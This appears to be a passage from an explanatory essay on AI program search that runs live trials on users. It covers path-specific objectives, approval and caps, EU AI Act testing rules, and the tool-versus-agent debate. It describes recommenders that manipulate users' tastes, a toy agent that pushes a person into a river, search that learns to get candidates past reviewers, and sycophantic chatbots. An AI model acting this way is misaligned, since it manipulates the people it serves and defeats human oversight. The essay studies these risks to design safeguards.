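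The shop quickly runs out of visitors who haven't already been in a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 sales per 1,000 visitors, it needs about 6,700 visitors per page. With 100,000 regular visitors, it can test 13 candidates against one control group before it has to reuse people, who, unlike chips, can't be reset between tests.

A candidate can still change its own users during its trial, and a short trial favours tricks that raise the score immediately. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos would have failed a three-week test, even though it later raised watch time. To catch misleading short-term results, a company can track a long-term holdout and let people veto a release on that evidence, without giving the figures to the search. Some information still reaches the search if it builds only on programs that survived the vetoes, because the long-term results then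 affect which candidates it keeps, though they provide far less detail than a score would.

### Leaving changes in people out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed changing the score so that it gives no credit for altering people. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it ought to be like and easy to manipulate, as with someone's political beliefs. An ordinary score for an action *a* is *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *Z*ₐ is the delicate state that follows the action. The path-specific score is

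*U*(*a*, *Z*_default),

where *Z*_default is the delicate state that would have followed some default action. The action still gets full credit for whatever it achieves by other routes.

Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of cooking articles and 30% of political ones, and a month of political articles would raise the second figure to 50%. If recommenders are scored by clicks at the end of the month, one that pushes politics beats one that offers cooking by 50 to 40. If the score holds the reader's tastes at their starting values, the cooking recommender wins by 40 to 30, but the site gets ten fewer clicks per hundred articles than it could have had.

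Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default: simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the delicate state normally develops, or freeze that state at its current value. They regard simulation as the most principled choice and the other two as approximations.

In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path gives a reward of 1, and the short path gives 10 if the person is out of the way. The agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does this, while an agent that scores its options as if the person will stay put takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path, so it responds to the person's position (the delicate state) without having a reason to change it.

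The researchers also used the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate. All three versions reduced the drift in those interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, by contrast, eventually led to more drift. Interests still drifted under every method, even with random recommendations, because readers in this simulation come to like whatever they see. A path-specific score removes the incentive to change people, but it doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the method safe only for stable states, meaning states that rarely go wrong unless something is trying to change them.

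Applying this to real people is much harder. Someone has to make a moral choice about which traits are delicate and map how the program affects them. Beliefs are hard to observe. When effects unfold over several steps, designers cannot determine the path-specific score from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or strong assumptions. That requires a model of users, and Kenton and colleagues showed that a model fitted to past clicks can bring the incentive back. A safer model might use surveys, or choices people made before they encountered the system. Such data are scarce and go out of date, and people's survey answers often differ from what they click.

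### Approval, caps and stopping rules

The simplest safeguard is for a person to approve each candidate before its trial. This stops obviously harmful candidates before anyone encounters them, but takes time. At 15 minutes each, Klarna's nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks would have occupied about a dozen full-time reviewers. Reviewing YouTube's roughly 100 experiments a week would take about 25 hours. It makes sense to send reviewers only the candidates that have already done well offline.

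Software can reject many other programs first. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises AlphaEvolve users to check each program's security, legal compliance and general risk before running it, and to give failures a score such as −10,000. For rules about what counts as a workable solution, it recommends milder penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to obeying them, because these help steer the search toward programs that obey the rules. This is good advice for offline tests, but a live loop also needs a check that refuses to trial any program that breaks a rule, because even a program that narrowly breaks one should not reach customers.

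Capping the number of visitors who see each candidate limits the damage when reviewers misjudge one. If the shop's plain page makes 40 sales per 1,000 visitors, a candidate capped at 1,000 visitors can lose only about 40 sales, even if it sells nothing. But a trial of that size, with an equal control group, can reliably detect only a drop in sales of about half or more. The shop could use these small trials to eliminate the worst pages, then ask for a second approval to test the remaining ones on 6,700 visitors each. It also needs a cap on the whole search, since a hundred small trials could reach 100,000 visitors.

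People should write the stopping rules before a trial begins. For example, the trial might end after two weeks, or earlier if sales fall by half or complaints pass a set number. Limits in an agent's prompt, such as YouTube's guardrails, work only if the agent follows them. A limit in the traffic system or on the payment account applies regardless of what the agent proposes, as long as the agent can't edit it.

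Approval fails when reviewers can't foresee a candidate's effects. For example, they may find nothing wrong with a flattering message. Tired reviewers may also approve almost everything. If the search keeps a record of rejections, it may learn to write candidates that look acceptable, and the reviewers then become part of the evaluator. Engineers can leave rejections out of the record, but then they will see similar bad ideas again.

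### European rules on real-world testing

The EU AI Act already requires several of these limits for some systems. Its exemption for most research and testing before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are test programmes run with the authorities. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment among the high-risk areas. These rules would probably cover a search for a better program to screen job applicants, but not a search for a better checkout page.

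A company that wants to run such a test must:

- submit a plan that covers the aims, methods, places, people and duration, and have the national authority approve it (30 days of silence counts as approval where national law allows that);
- finish within six months, or twelve if it notifies the authority and explains why;
- have qualified people oversee the test, and ensure that the system's decisions can be reversed and disregarded;
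- report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't mitigate the problem immediately.

The company is liable for any damage. Article 60 sets no limit on spending.

Participants must also give informed consent in advance. Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act, the company first has to explain the aims of the test, any likely inconvenience and how long participation should last. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

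As of late 2026 these rules apply in amended form. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its provisions on real-world testing have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. They extend Article 60 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products. A new article of the EU AI Act, *Article 60a*, lets member states allow tests in a further group of products, which now includes machinery. These tests must meet most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but not the requirement that decisions be reversible.

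The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The conditions for testing therefore took effect well before most of the duties that come with selling such a system.

Article 60 treats a test as a temporary trial of an AI system and doesn't specify whether a hundred successive candidates count as one test or many. A company that needed a new plan and a 30-day wait for each candidate could run only about twelve tests a year if it tested them one after another. With a single plan for all of them, the authority would be approving programs that did not yet exist.

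### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restrictions of this kind are unstable. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to someone else.

Branwen argues on economic grounds that people slow the system down. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If *h* is one half, the process can at most double in speed. People also get worse at catching errors as they lose practice. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, human judgement once added a great deal, but from around 2007 players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

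The second argument, which Branwen considers more important, is about learning. A system that chooses its own data can concentrate on what it doesn't yet know, whereas a fixed dataset mostly repeats familiar cases and leaves out mistakes that experts avoid. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. In program search, a live loop can run whichever trial would teach it most, while a log contains only what the old program tried.

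Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

### The case for bounded tools

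The argument that approval slows the loop too much is weakest for trials on the public. If a trial takes two weeks, waiting a full day for approval makes the cycle only 7% longer. But if a training run takes five minutes, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, a five-minute review halves the speed. Approval therefore adds relatively little delay where it protects people, and companies can most safely skip it where the delay is greatest, when a candidate affects only a computer. Reviewing trials on the public would still require staff, since a company may want to run many at once.

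A system can also learn by acting without acting on people. AlphaGo played its games against itself entirely inside computers. A sealed search can also take many of the actions in Branwen's other examples, such as choosing which data to train on or how to set up a network. Live trials still have an advantage where no good simulator exists, and the most important such case is human behaviour.

The proof compares systems by their score. An agent's extra options include raising the score by changing or misleading the people who supply it, so an agent that does "at least as well" may get more clicks while leaving readers worse informed. This answers the claim that agents give better results, but not the claim that the market will choose them, since a company paid by the click may still prefer the agent.

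Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* addressed the market argument. It described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, some of which develop new services. AI could then speed up its own progress without any single system pursuing long-term goals in the world. Branwen's essay links to the report and summarizes it as arguing that narrow tools will win economically even though agency has benefits.

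Google's scheduler search is a good example of such a service, because it returned a formula that engineers could read and test before they used it. Buyers have ordinary commercial reasons to want a bounded component, since it is easier to check, replace and insure.

But bounded services can combine into a system that acts. YouTube's two agents each have a limited job, but together they adapt to viewers through their shared journal. Drexler's approach therefore protects people only if someone also controls how the services connect. Large video platforms already run live loops, which suggests that the market does not reliably prevent such connections.

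### What staying offline costs

The gain lost by staying offline depends mainly on how well offline scores predict live ones. For the scheduler, the loss was close to zero because the simulator's results matched the fleet's. The live tests in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* give a rough idea of the loss for a video recommender. Training on a learned reward model achieved almost nine-tenths of the gain in watch time that came from training on real users' signals. YouTube's four reward settings had no offline measure, so staying offline would have meant giving up the whole gain.

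Estimates from logged data can even be more precise than those from a live trial. Douglas and colleagues prove that a well-designed log can estimate a candidate's value with less error than running the candidate itself, while also giving users better results during data collection. But the proof assumes the designer already knows the candidate and how people respond to each option, and a company that knew this would have little need for a test. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) describes ordinary A/B testing as still the gold standard in practice. It uses weighting to make live tests more precise when the two programs make similar choices, which would let a company get the same answer from fewer people.

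Live results correct errors in prediction but do not fix a bad metric. Meta's chatbots trained to earn hearts and the sycophantic version of ChatGPT both did well in live tests. In both cases the live score rewarded the same mistake, so staying offline would have lost little of value.

A company can also test a shortlist live to recover much of what it loses. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates whose live results would follow a normal distribution, and their offline scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those results. The candidate with the best offline score would be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one, on average. Precise live trials of all 100 would identify one about 2.5 standard deviations better. Live trials of only the ten with the best offline scores would identify one about 2.2 better, so a tenth of the trials would achieve nearly nine-tenths of the possible gain.

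This calculation covers a single batch. Over many rounds, the search may come to favor candidates that exploit flaws in the offline score, which will lower the correlation. Engineers can refit the score using the live results from each shortlist, but the search is then learning from people's responses again, because those results guide the next round of candidates.
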